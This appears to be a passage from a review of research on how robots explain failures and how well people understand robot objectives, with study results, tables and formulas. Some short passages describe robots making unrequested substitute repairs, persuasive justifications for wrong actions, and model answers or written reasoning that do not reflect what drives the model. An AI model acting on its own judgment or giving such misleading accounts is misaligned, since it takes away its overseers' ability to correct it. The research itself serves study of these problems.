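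Das and colleagues recommend giving both the cause and the history. Explanations with history improved people's diagnosis and choice of remedy compared with no explanation, but the reported tests do not show that adding history to the cause helps further. The full explanation was especially useful for failures people could not see. It significantly improved both diagnosis and choice of remedy for those failures, but only diagnosis for visible ones.

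An earlier experiment with 45 people shows why confidence is a poor measure of an explanation. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, found that people were more confident they had identified the failed action when the explanation named it. Adding the cause made no significant further difference to their confidence, but people who were also told the cause chose the right remedy significantly more often. In both experiments, people chose remedies in a questionnaire and did not have to carry them out.

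### Generating the explanation

The researchers wrote these explanations by hand. For the 2021 study, they also built a system that generates them from the robot's data:

1. A small neural network reads the names of the objects around the robot and condenses them into a list of numbers.
2. The system adds measurements, such as the robot's distance from the object, the object's distance from its neighbors, and which actions succeeded or failed.
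3. A second network turns all this into a sentence, one word at a time.

The networks learned from 60 kitchen simulations that the researchers had labeled with the correct explanations. In a simulated office with different objects, the system produced exactly the right explanation 82% of the time, averaged over ten trained versions. It had trouble distinguishing between objects that were too far away and objects that were too close to others. Mistaking the second problem for the first would lead a person to move the object closer to the robot instead of clearing the space around it.

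Another 41 people diagnosed failures in the office. Those who received generated explanations improved significantly more at naming causes than those who received none. Their improvement at naming remedies was just short of significance (p = .060), while that of people who received hand-written explanations was significant (p = .038). The generated and hand-written explanations did not differ significantly on either measure, and Das and colleagues conclude that they work equally well. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The researchers also used the version that had done best of the ten in the office simulations, so the generated explanations were probably more accurate than the average suggests.

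### Whether people complete the repair

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people worked with a physical Baxter robot to put 16 household objects on a shelf over four rounds, and had to repair its failures. The robot failed with nine of the objects. It could not pick some up, others were too heavy for it to carry, and others belonged in a spot on the shelf that it could not reach.

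After each failure, the robot shook its head and gave a short, medium or full explanation. The short one gave the failed action, the medium one added the cause, and the full one also included the last successful action. Each ended with a request for help.

In the first round, the benefit depended on the type of failure:

- **Picking up:** Everyone who received a short or full explanation handed the robot the object. The problem was obvious without further detail.
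- **Carrying:** People succeeded 82% of the time with the short explanation, 55% with the medium one and 97% with the full one. Only 11 people received the medium explanation, and by the third round all of them succeeded.
- **Placing:** People succeeded 18% of the time with the short explanation and 61% with the full one. Many of the others probably put the object on the upper shelf, not realizing that it belonged on the lower one.

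The improvement in placing may have come more from the robot's request than from its explanation of the failure. With the short explanation, the robot said "Place it for me" without saying where. With the full one, it asked the person to put the object on the part of the shelf that the robot could not reach. A robot that knows how a person can fix a failure can ask for that help directly.

Khanna and colleagues also tested whether the robot could shorten its explanations over time. These are the success rates for placing, with 11 people in each group:

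| Explanations over the four rounds | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Short every time | 18% | 18% |
| Medium every time | 45% | 36% |
| Full every time | 73% | 73% |
| Full, medium, short, none | 18% | 45% |
| Full, then short three times | 36% | 64% |

The researchers conclude that people respond better to short explanations after receiving full ones. The last group's results fit this conclusion, but its advantage over people who always got short explanations was not significant in round 3. The fourth group's results are unclear because its performance fell in round 4 according to the text, but rose according to the published success rates.

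After the first round, people's satisfaction ratings for the explanations did not differ significantly between the three levels (p = .29), even though those who got the short explanation usually put the object in the wrong place.

A correct explanation can also fail because the helper does not know the words in it. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested this in a browser game. Some participants wrote requests for help on a robot's behalf, and others tried to carry them out. In one task, the helper had to connect two robot parts with made-up names such as "Vornak". Some helpers saw labels on the parts and others did not:

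| What the request contained | Success with labels | Success without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Part names only | 89% | 7% |
| Part names and visible descriptions | 94% | 58% |
| Visible descriptions only | 86% | 69% |

The writers chose their own wording, so those who described the parts may also have written clearer requests in other ways. But helpers without labels had no other way to learn what a "Vornak" was, so the descriptions probably accounted for much of the difference. The problem remained when language models wrote the requests. Three recent models wrote 24 requests across all the game's tasks, and 70 people tried to carry them out. Helpers with the extra information succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 58% for those without it.

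### Warning people before the failure

A robot can report some failures before they happen. If the screw bin is empty, for example, it can say so before it reaches for a screw. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, built this ability into a Fetch robot that assembled kits of gearbox parts. They added monitors that continuously checked the assumptions behind each action, for example that the camera image was up to date. When an assumption failed, the robot gave the reason and named the step it would not be able to complete.

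The researchers compared these warnings with two kinds of message after the failure. One was just "I could not complete my task." The other gave the failed step and action, such as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." Each of 186 people watched three videos, one with each kind of message, and picked the cause of the failure from a list. The percentages who picked correctly were:

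| Actual cause | No explanation | Explanation afterwards | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The container for the screws was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The warnings helped with all three failures, but they stated the underlying cause, while the later explanations stated only the action that had failed. The study therefore does not show whether an earlier explanation is better than a later one with the same content. Participants also did not have to fix anything, so the study did not test whether having more time helps people prevent a failure.

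The explanation after the failure was misleading when the bin was empty. It was true that the robot could not detect a screw, but 52% of people concluded that the bin contained screws that the robot had missed. Someone who believed this might adjust the lighting or the camera instead of refilling the bin.

People also rated the robot that gave warnings as more intelligent (4.6 out of 7 on average) than the robot that explained afterwards (4.1) or the one that gave no explanation (3.6). Trust ratings followed the same order. For the moved bin, though, the later explanation did not help people identify the cause any better than no explanation, so higher ratings do not guarantee better diagnoses.

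### When the robot makes its own repair

A robot may be able to work around a problem and explain what it did. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied this with stories about household robots. In one, a person asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else has told it to keep the counter clear, so it puts them on the table instead. Each of 162 people read one of six stories in four versions and judged whether the robot had acted appropriately:

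| What the robot did | Responses calling it appropriate |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with no explanation | 25% |
| Made a repair and named the type of conflict | 48% |
| Made a repair and gave the reason for the conflict | 68% |
| Made a repair and gave the reasons for the conflict and the repair | 77% |

Trust and satisfaction were also higher when the robot made a repair. These results measure people's approval of the repair, not whether it solved the problem. A robot with a mistaken objective could win the same approval by giving a convincing reason for the wrong action.

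Some repairs were poor substitutes for what the person wanted. In one story, a robot that could not walk the dogs let them out the back door instead, and 65% of people who judged this repair called it inappropriate. In a second study, 24 people discussed such cases after interacting with a physical robot, and they generally wanted the robot to stop and ask before attempting a repair that could endanger someone.

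### Diagnosing failures from video

The systems of Das and LeMasurier relied on a list of causes that researchers had prepared. Newer systems diagnose failures by giving recordings of the robot to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

For *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), Zeng, Zhou and colleagues collected 5,202 recordings of a real two-armed robot, most of them failures. Given a video, a model had to judge whether the task had failed, find where the problem began, identify its type and cause, and suggest a correction. Among 16 existing models, the best scores were 55% on multiple-choice questions and 40% on open-ended ones. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the newest models would do.

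The researchers then trained a smaller model on their recordings and used it to supervise a robot. The model gave corrections as text and as symbols drawn on the camera image, such as an arrow showing which way to move the gripper. These corrections improved the robot's performance by an average of 22.2%. The robot used them directly, so the result does not show whether they would help a person.

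Other recent systems also produce corrections for the robot. The model in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) classifies an attempt on video as a success or a failure. For a failure, it picks one of four types, such as closing the gripper too weakly or too late, and writes a correction that a controller can execute. *FailSafe* (2025) pairs examples of failures with recovery actions and checks that each action leads to success.

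*RAIDER* (2025) gives a language model tools for checking the robot's surroundings. It explained the problem correctly in 89% of cases, and its errors most often came from not making all the necessary checks. Its explanations also helped a language model plan a recovery. Given only a description of the scene, the planner succeeded 0% to 81% of the time, depending on the set of problems, compared with 56% to 95% when given only RAIDER's explanation.

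A correct diagnosis can still lead to the wrong repair. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) therefore scores separately whether the model detects the failure, identifies its cause, chooses the right step to return to, and writes a workable plan. An answer counts as fully correct only if all four are right.

### What a wrong diagnosis does to the repair

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, measured the cost of an incomplete diagnosis. Their simulated robot had to hold a key turned in a lock with one hand while pushing the door with the other. In 386 failed attempts, the hands had acted at different times, the push had been too weak, or both. The researchers replayed each failure with up to two attempts at repair:

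| How the robot chose its corrections | Repaired on the first try | Repaired within two tries |
|---|---|---|
| It named one cause and tried one correction at a time | 206 | 211 |
| It checked whether the hands had overlapped, then tried both corrections if the first failed | 200 | 297 |
| It knew the true cause | 289 | 297 |

Naming a single cause worked especially badly when there were two. It led to repairs in only three of 119 such failures, while the other two approaches each led to repairs in 81. When the hand with the key was late, the robot's sensors could not detect whether the push had also been too weak. An honest explanation would have been "My hands were out of time, and I may also have pushed too weakly," so that a person would know to check both.

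The wording of a question can also produce a wrong diagnosis. The researchers used three phrasings to ask a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, whether the hand with the key had been late. Its answers scored 0.98 with one phrasing and 0.47 with another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier could identify the right answer from the model's internal activity almost perfectly. The information was therefore in the model, but its answers did not always reflect it, and a person reading a single fluent answer could not tell whether it did.

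A confident wrong diagnosis can lead a person to make a useless repair and stop looking for the real cause. None of the user studies above deliberately gave people false explanations to measure this effect. A robot could reduce the risk by reporting what it observed as well as what it concluded. For example, a robot that reports "My camera is faulty" could add "I see no screws in the bin", so that the person knows to check the bin too.

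People also need a way to dispute the robot's diagnosis of a failure. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that explaining a robot's mistaken belief does not by itself let the person correct it. The paper combines explanations with a way for the person to help the robot recover.

### Fixing the incident or correcting the robot

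Most of these repairs deal with a single incident. If someone moves a cup within reach, the robot can finish the task, but it will fail again the next time a cup is too far away. Whether the robot also needs to learn something depends on the cause. A coffee spill, for example, could call for quite different responses:

| Cause of the spill | Repair for now | Lasting correction |
|---|---|---|
| The cup was wet and slipped | Dry the cup | Possibly none |
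| The robot learned to grip too loosely | Hand it the cup again | Demonstrate a firmer grip |
| The robot puts too little weight on keeping the cup upright | Refill the cup | Correct the learned objective |

Failure explanations are least likely to reveal problems that don't cause errors. In the system by Das and colleagues, a failure is an action that ends in an error. A coffee robot that passes too close to a laptop completes every action without an error, so it has no failure to explain. The teacher has to notice the problem, or the robot has to ask beforehand how far from the laptop it should stay.

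A robot that learns from people also has to tell whether a person is repairing a failure or teaching it something. If a teacher moves the laptop aside so that the robot can finish, the robot could take this to mean that its path was fine. If the teacher pushes the arm away from the laptop, the robot has evidence that it should change its objective. The robot could ask, "Should I do this every time?" before learning from either action.

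## Measuring what people believe about a robot's objective

After a robot has explained a failure, previewed a plan or shown chosen examples, researchers need to find out what the teacher now believes about it. People's ratings of how well they understand the robot mostly reflect how confident they feel, although they are the easiest measure to collect. In the studies by Lee and by Richter and colleagues, the people who gave the highest ratings were not the ones who predicted or taught best. People rarely notice a misunderstanding until the robot does something that contradicts it, so researchers can measure understanding better by asking them to commit to an answer that could prove wrong.

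### Four tests of understanding

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, found no standard way to test whether someone understands a robot's reward function. They proposed four tests for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes which features the robot considers and which count most | Overlap with the robot's features and their order |
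| Feature sub-selection | Picks the robot's features from a list that includes false ones, and weighs them | Overlap, as above |
| Preference elicitation | Picks the best of several trajectories by the robot's standards | Share of correct choices |
| Best demonstration | Shows the path they think is best by the robot's standards | Share of the best possible reward |

The overlap is the number of items that the person's answer and the robot's objective have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the coffee robot considers uprightness, distance from the laptop and height above the table, in that order of importance. Its objective then has six items: three features and three comparisons between them. Someone who names only uprightness and height, and puts uprightness first, gets three of the six items and scores 0.5. If they also say that the robot cares about speed,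 but less than about uprightness, they add two false items and the score falls to 3/8, or about 0.38.

A free response may leave out something the person knows but didn't think to mention. A list avoids this, but it can suggest the laptop to someone who had never considered it, so it makes sense to ask for the free response first.

The score for the best demonstration is based on regret, which Lee and colleagues also used to test people after closed-loop teaching:

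score = 1 − (R* − R_person) / R*

R* is the reward of the best path and R_person is the reward of the path the person showed. If these are 10 and 8, the score is 0.8. The formula works only when the best reward is positive, a restriction that plain regret does not have. In a task with only penalties, where the best path gets −10 and the person's gets −15, the formula gives 1.5, so a poor answer scores higher than a perfect one.

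In another test, called verification, people see a behavior and say whether the robot would produce it. Sanneman and Shah mention an earlier study that included such a test. Verification can expose mistakes that a choice between two paths would miss. Someone might correctly pick the wide detour over a collision with the laptop but mistakenly believe that the robot would never pass within 10 cm of it. Asking them about a path that passes at 10 cm would reveal that belief.

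### Agreement about features and agreement about behavior

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, tested four such measures with people, then used factor analysis to look for scores that rise and fall together and may therefore reflect the same underlying quantity. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), reports that the analysis found two components, which suggests that the measures reflect more than one kind of understanding. Feature alignment is how closely the person's features and weights match the robot's. Policy alignment is how closely the behavior the person considers best matches the robot's behavior.

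A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the coffee robot loses 1 point for every extra 10 cm of path, 4 points for passing close to a person and nothing for passing close to a laptop. Two teachers predict its path on three test tables, where the laptop is always in front of a seated person, so the robot passes close to both or to neither.

Teacher A has the weights wrong and thinks the robot loses 4 points for the laptop and nothing for the person. Teacher B knows every weight but assumes the robot will always avoid whatever has the largest penalty, however long the detour.

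| Situation | Extra path to go around | What the robot does | Teacher A predicts | Teacher B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: laptop and person | 20 cm | Goes around | Goes around | Goes around |
| Test: laptop and person | 50 cm | Passes close | Passes close | Goes around |
| Test: laptop and person | 80 cm | Passes close | Passes close | Goes around |
| New: laptop alone | 20 cm | Passes close | Goes around | Passes close |

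Teacher A gets every test right and Teacher B gets only one, but when the person leaves and the laptop stays, only Teacher B is right.

If both teachers want the robot to avoid laptops, Teacher A's error is more serious. All of Teacher A's predictions came true, so Teacher A has no reason to correct the robot until it carries coffee right past an unattended laptop. Teacher B knows that the robot's objective gives laptops no weight and can correct that beforehand.

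Teacher B's error also matters, because someone who sees that the person has the largest penalty may think the robot will always keep its distance from people, when it will pass close to them whenever the detour is longer than 40 cm. To judge whether a weight is high enough, a teacher must be able to predict what the robot will do with it.

Small errors about the size of a weight matter less because they rarely change a prediction, as with the delivery robot's penalty for mud. The dangerous errors are about which feature the robot responds to. A prediction test detects them only if it includes situations where one feature is present without the other, such as a table with a laptop and nobody sitting at it.

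### Describing an agent and predicting it

An early experiment found a similar split in what people learned from explanations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people without AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. People predicted its choice, then saw what it did, along with one of four displays:

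- **No explanation:** only the agent's action and the score.
- **Saliency maps:** pictures in which brighter areas marked the objects that most affected the agent's estimates.
- **Reward bars:** for each possible attack, the points the agent expected to gain or lose from each source, such as damage to an enemy fort.
- **Both:** the saliency maps and the reward bars.

At the end, people described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for four basic concepts. People who saw both displays gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw no explanation (p = .005). The reward bars helped significantly (p = .012), while the saliency maps had a weaker effect (p = .086).

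People's predictions did not show the same benefit. None of the four groups got better at predicting the agent during the session. At three decision points, people with both displays were the least accurate and people with no explanation were the most accurate. Some people with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen, while those without explanations used simple rules, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

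The higher scores for descriptions may partly reflect information shown in the displays. One of the basic concepts was that the agent tried to maximize its score, and the reward bars showed this almost directly. But the bars also showed a flaw that was hard to see in the agent's behavior. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its allies at random, and it still predicted large penalties for harming them even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the reward bars. The finished agent attacked allies only when it had no other choice, so a test of prediction alone might not have detected what these eight people understood.

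### Comparing rankings

A teacher can understand a robot's objective perfectly and still not know whether it is the right one. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compares a reward function directly with what a person wants. The person ranks a set of behaviors from best to worst, the software ranks the same behaviors by their reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

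coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The paper gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward function assigns 10 to a safe trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A fourth option is a risky drive that has a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function prefers it to staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked:

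| Rank | Reward function | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe trip | Safe trip |
| 2 | Risky drive | Staying parked |
| 3 | Staying parked | Risky drive |
| 4 | Crash | Crash |

The four options make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. If the crash counted as −90, the risky drive would have an expected reward of 0 and tie with staying parked, which would raise the coefficient to 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.91. With any larger penalty, the rankings would match and the coefficient would be 1.

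Doubling every reward changes neither the robot's behavior nor the coefficient. But the coefficient counts every reversed pair equally, whether the person barely prefers one option or considers the other a disaster. It also covers only the behaviors in the ranking. If the laptop stood in front of a person in all of them, the robot in the earlier example could get a perfect score while giving the laptop no weight. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking behaviors that differ widely.

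Eleven people who had experience with reinforcement learning took part in a test of the coefficient. Each person repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that had to find food and water on a small grid, trying to match an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The ranking actually came from the task's scoring rule.

| What people saw | Chose the better reward function | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
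|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, coefficients and a graph of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Both improvements in accuracy were significant. However, people could get the right answer by picking the reward function with the higher coefficient, so the study shows that the coefficient is useful but doesn't show that people understood the reward functions better. Most said they understood them better, but ratings of this kind proved unreliable in other studies. Two people liked the coefficient without the graph least because a single number gave them too little information. A teacher could similarly tell from a coefficient of 0.67 that something is wrong, but not which pair of behaviors needs correcting.

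In a later experiment, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task, setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All 11 could see which trajectory in each pair an expert preferred and how much reward their own weights gave to both. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on their final weights landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five people's (p = .042 on a one-sided test). The 20% average and its standard error imply that one of those five people's agents landed on the target almost every time and the other four people's almost never did, so one more successful person in that group would have changed the result considerably. People who saw the coefficient also reported about 30% less workload, but they still adjusted the weights an average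 of 44 times, compared with 50 for those who didn't.

The number of judgments the coefficient needs depends on the task. On the small grid, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely matched those from 1,200, but a full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs. In a racing game, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient reliably predicted people's later preferences only when there were enough judgments. Its main experiments collected at most 40 judgments, probably too few for the coefficient to help much. A teacher who has corrected a robot only a few times would have even fewer.

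### A driving test for the robot

With well-chosen questions, a person may need to ask only a few. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare their method to a driving test. The person asks the robot which of two trajectories it prefers, and the robot passes if it gives the person's own answer every time. For a pair in which the person prefers A to B, the robot's weights must satisfy:

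θ_robot · (μ_A − μ_B) > 0

Lee and colleagues used this kind of constraint to choose examples, but here it limits the robot's weights instead of the person's beliefs. The software drops any question whose answer follows from the answers to the others, which can leave a very short test.

When the laptop is on the table and nobody is sitting there, path A takes a 20 cm detour and path B passes close to the laptop. The robot loses 2 points on path A for the extra distance and nothing on path B, so the result is −2 and the robot fails. This question shows the problem that Teacher A missed after three correct predictions. If the robot lost 3 points for passing close to a laptop, the result would be +1 and the robot would pass.

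In one example from Brown and colleagues, a robot on an island gets 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each ordinary square it crosses and 50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to prove that its objective leads to the right behavior everywhere on the island. One asks whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering further, and the other asks whether it prefers crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

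Real teachers can't usually write down their weights, so the software has to build the test from their preferences. In a driving simulator, the researchers reduced 100 preferences from a simulated person to a six-question test that correctly sorted every reward function they tried. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

The proof assumes that the robot always chooses the best behavior for some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features the robot shares with the person. Suppose the coffee robot has no feature for the laptop but has learned to stay away from the left side of the table. If the laptop is on the left in every question, the robot can pass the test and still fail when someone moves the laptop. Brown and colleagues respond that features can be complex, that robots can sometimes detect when they lack a feature and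 ask for it, and that an approximate match may be good enough. These are reasonable answers, but people most need the test when a robot lacks a feature and hasn't detected that it does.

The guarantee also disappears if the robot can only show what it would do next, as with many neural policies. A correct action in one situation does not prove that the robot would choose it again, especially if it uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise each time. Brown and colleagues offer shorter approximate tests for such robots, but these can pass a robot that should fail.

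### How the gap changes during a lesson

All of these measures give a result for one moment, but during a lesson both the robot's objective and the teacher's beliefs keep changing. To compare when a robot learns with when it appears to learn, Dallas and colleagues place both on a scale with four main positions:

| Position | When the robot learns |
|---|---|
| No coupling | Never |
| Singular coupling | Once, usually after the lesson |
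| Iterative coupling | After each attempt or part of the task |
| Step coupling | Continuously |

The gap between the robot's position and the one the teacher perceives suggests how the teacher's beliefs will go wrong. If a robot learns only after the lesson but looks responsive throughout, the teacher's opinion of it can keep rising while its objective stays the same. The gap will then be widest just before the update, when the teacher is deciding whether to stop.

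People can teach a robot well even when it gives them a misleading impression of how it learns. Dallas and colleagues describe an experiment by Hou and colleagues (2023) in which the robot learned only after all the demonstrations were over. In one condition, it moved to a new starting position between demonstrations, which made it look as if it were learning along the way. People in that condition considered variety more important, and their demonstrations were more varied and produced better performance. A test of their mental model could have given them a low score for being wrong about when the robot learned, even though the mistake did no harm.

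Teachers can also change what they pay attention to. In the 204 responses that Hilpert and colleagues collected, people judged a robot partly by what the task required and partly by how it had behaved before. One wrote that "the robots aim has improved a lot". A teacher who judges by improvement may be satisfied with a robot that is much better but still wrong. Some people decided that the robot had mastered the task and needed no more help. Others seemed to think it had reached its limit, and suggested adding sensors or making the task easier instead of giving more feedback.

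The participants could not affect what the robots learned, and the researchers did not check the participants' beliefs against the robots' actual state. A study could measure that difference directly by pausing a real lesson after each update, putting the laptop in a new place, and having the teacher draw both the path they expect the robot to take and the path they want it to take. Comparing the expected path with the robot's plan would show whether the teacher's beliefs had kept up with the robot's updates.

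## Why complex objectives are harder to reveal and correct

The coffee robot's objective has had only a few features so far. A household robot's might have dozens, and the teacher would have to learn and remember each one. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, used several methods to explain reward functions with different numbers of features. With more features, people's workload rose and their understanding fell.

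Giving people the reward function directly worked well at every level of complexity, but explanations that included all or nearly all of it were associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, helped people understand the reward function better than any other method except giving it directly. When the reward had many features, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings.

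Direct information did much worse in Lee's follow-up, where people who saw only the weights were poor at predicting what two robots would do. Lee compared the weights with a long lesson that included practice, while Sanneman and Shah compared them with other explanations. A person can also know every weight and still struggle to work out the best path.

Sanneman found a similar trade-off in experiments that varied how many tasks people did at once and how many robots they dealt with. The abstractions had to suit the task and the person. People also rated scenarios with more robots more highly, perhaps because each robot then had a simpler plan.

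### What a simpler explanation leaves out

A good abstraction drops details that hardly affect the reward. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated abstractions automatically with a method called the information bottleneck:

maximize I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

X stands for the features of a situation, Y for the reward, and Z for the simplified explanation. I is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The first term measures how much the explanation reveals about the reward, and the second measures how much detail it keeps about the features. β sets how heavily that detail is penalized.

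For example, suppose a robot crosses six kinds of ground equally often and loses 10 points whenever it gets stuck. A simple explanation might divide them into firm and soft ground:

| Ground | Chance of getting stuck | Average penalty | Penalty in the simple explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0% | 0 | 1 (firm) |
| Gravel | 10% | 1 | 1 (firm) |
| Grass | 20% | 2 | 1 (firm) |
| Sand | 80% | 8 | 9 (soft) |
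| Mud | 90% | 9 | 9 (soft) |
| Shallow water | 100% | 10 | 9 (soft) |

Distinguishing all six takes log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, while distinguishing only firm from soft takes 1 bit. The information about the reward falls much less, from 0.60 bits to 0.53. With a penalty of β = 0.1 per bit, the simple explanation scores higher, at 0.53 − 0.10 = 0.43 compared with 0.60 − 0.26 = 0.34 for the full one. With β = 0.01, the full explanation scores higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.52.

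The simple explanation is wrong by 1 point per square for four of the six kinds of ground. Someone who relies on it would expect the robot to cross three squares of grass, for a penalty of 3, instead of four squares of pavement, for a penalty of 4. The robot would actually take the pavement, because its real penalty is 0 for that route and 6 for the grass. A teacher who wants the robot to keep off the grass also can't tell that it already prefers pavement, because the explanation calls both "firm".

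Sanneman and colleagues measure this kind of error as distortion, the average squared difference between the reward and the best prediction of it from the explanation. The average penalties in the table have a distortion of 0.67. Dividing the ground into dry (pavement, gravel and sand) and damp (grass, mud and water) would also take 1 bit, but the distortion would be 12.7. Two equally simple explanations can therefore differ greatly in distortion.

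The researchers tested whether distortion predicts people's understanding and whether complexity, the second term in the formula, predicts their workload. They ran two online surveys and analyzed data from 45 people in each. In one survey, each square of a 5-by-5 grid had a reward, which either fell smoothly with distance from the best square or was random. In the other, the reward depended on how much blue a color contained, either smoothly or in steps. People saw heat maps that merged the squares or colors into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped them by something irrelevant, such as the amount of red, so that distortion could vary while complexity stayed the same. People then ranked features by importance, drew the best path and rated their workload.

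| Reward | Distortion and correct ranking | Distortion and quality of path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Color, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Color, in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When the researchers combined the two rewards in each survey and allowed for differences between people, workload rose significantly with complexity in both surveys. But in the color survey, distortion still did not significantly predict the quality of people's paths (p = .12). Some people found the best path by guessing. People also had to translate the heat map of colors onto a separate grid, where they drew their paths. A teacher who reads about a robot's objective on a chart and then has to picture the arm's movement faces a similar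 problem. The correlations with ranking are less surprising, since a map with the wrong rewards leads people to the wrong ranking.

Like choosing clips by importance, this method can hide a mistake in the objective. If the coffee robot gives the laptop no weight, an abstraction will group the space beside the laptop with the empty part of the table. A teacher might notice that nothing marks the laptop on a heat map of the table, but a short written summary would leave the laptop out.

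### When people and robots use different features

Grouping features works only if the robot has features that people recognize. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that people and robots cannot reasonably be expected to share features without deliberate effort. Designers who choose features by hand cannot foresee everything that matters to a person. A neural network can find its own features, but it may pick up coincidences in the training data. If the demonstrations showed the robot avoiding laptops, and every laptop stood beside a lamp, the network might learn to avoid lamps.

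Bobu and colleagues define how well the two sets of features match:

alignment = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of robot features)

φ_R denotes the robot's features and φ_H the person's features in the same situation. F turns the robot's features into weighted sums that come as close as possible to the person's features. The formula adds up the remaining error over all situations and subtracts a penalty λ for each robot feature, which discourages irrelevant features.

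Suppose a person cares about the arm's distance from the laptop, but the robot measures only its distance from the left edge of the table. While the laptop stays at the left edge, the two distances are identical, say 10, 30 and 50 cm in three situations, so the error is zero. In a fourth situation, the laptop is at the right edge, and the arm is 50 cm from the left edge but 10 cm from the laptop. No single weight on the robot's measurement fits all four situations, and the smallest possible sum of squared errors is about 933 cm². A raw camera image, by contrast, contains the distance to the laptop, but no weighted sum of its pixels gives that distance.

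Nobody can calculate this score for a real teacher, because nobody can measure φ_H directly. But a mismatch affects explanations as well as corrections. If a teacher pushes the arm away from a laptop on the left, this robot can learn and explain only a preference for the right side of the table, which may puzzle the teacher.

A neural reward or policy may have no parts that anyone can name. Some robot models also compress their reasoning into internal numbers instead of text (*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, 2026), so the teacher cannot read it.

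The teacher can watch rollouts, but a few of them are unlikely to include rare situations. If a situation comes up once in 100 rollouts, ten random ones have about a 10% chance of including it, and it takes about 300 to reach a 95% chance. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million ways, which is too many to check one by one. Choosing the examples instead of sampling them at random helps, but the software needs criteria for which differences to look for, and a one-sided set can mislead people.

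### Written reasons that do not match the motion

Language can describe features that a robot's software doesn't list, so a robot that writes out its reasoning might seem to solve the problem. However, the reasons may not be what drives its actions. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes how vision-language-action models learn to reason in text. Their training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

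loss = λ_reason × (text loss) + λ_act × (action loss)

The first term is low when the model reproduces the example text, and the second is low when it reproduces the example actions. Nothing in the sum directly rewards agreement between the model's text and its actions.

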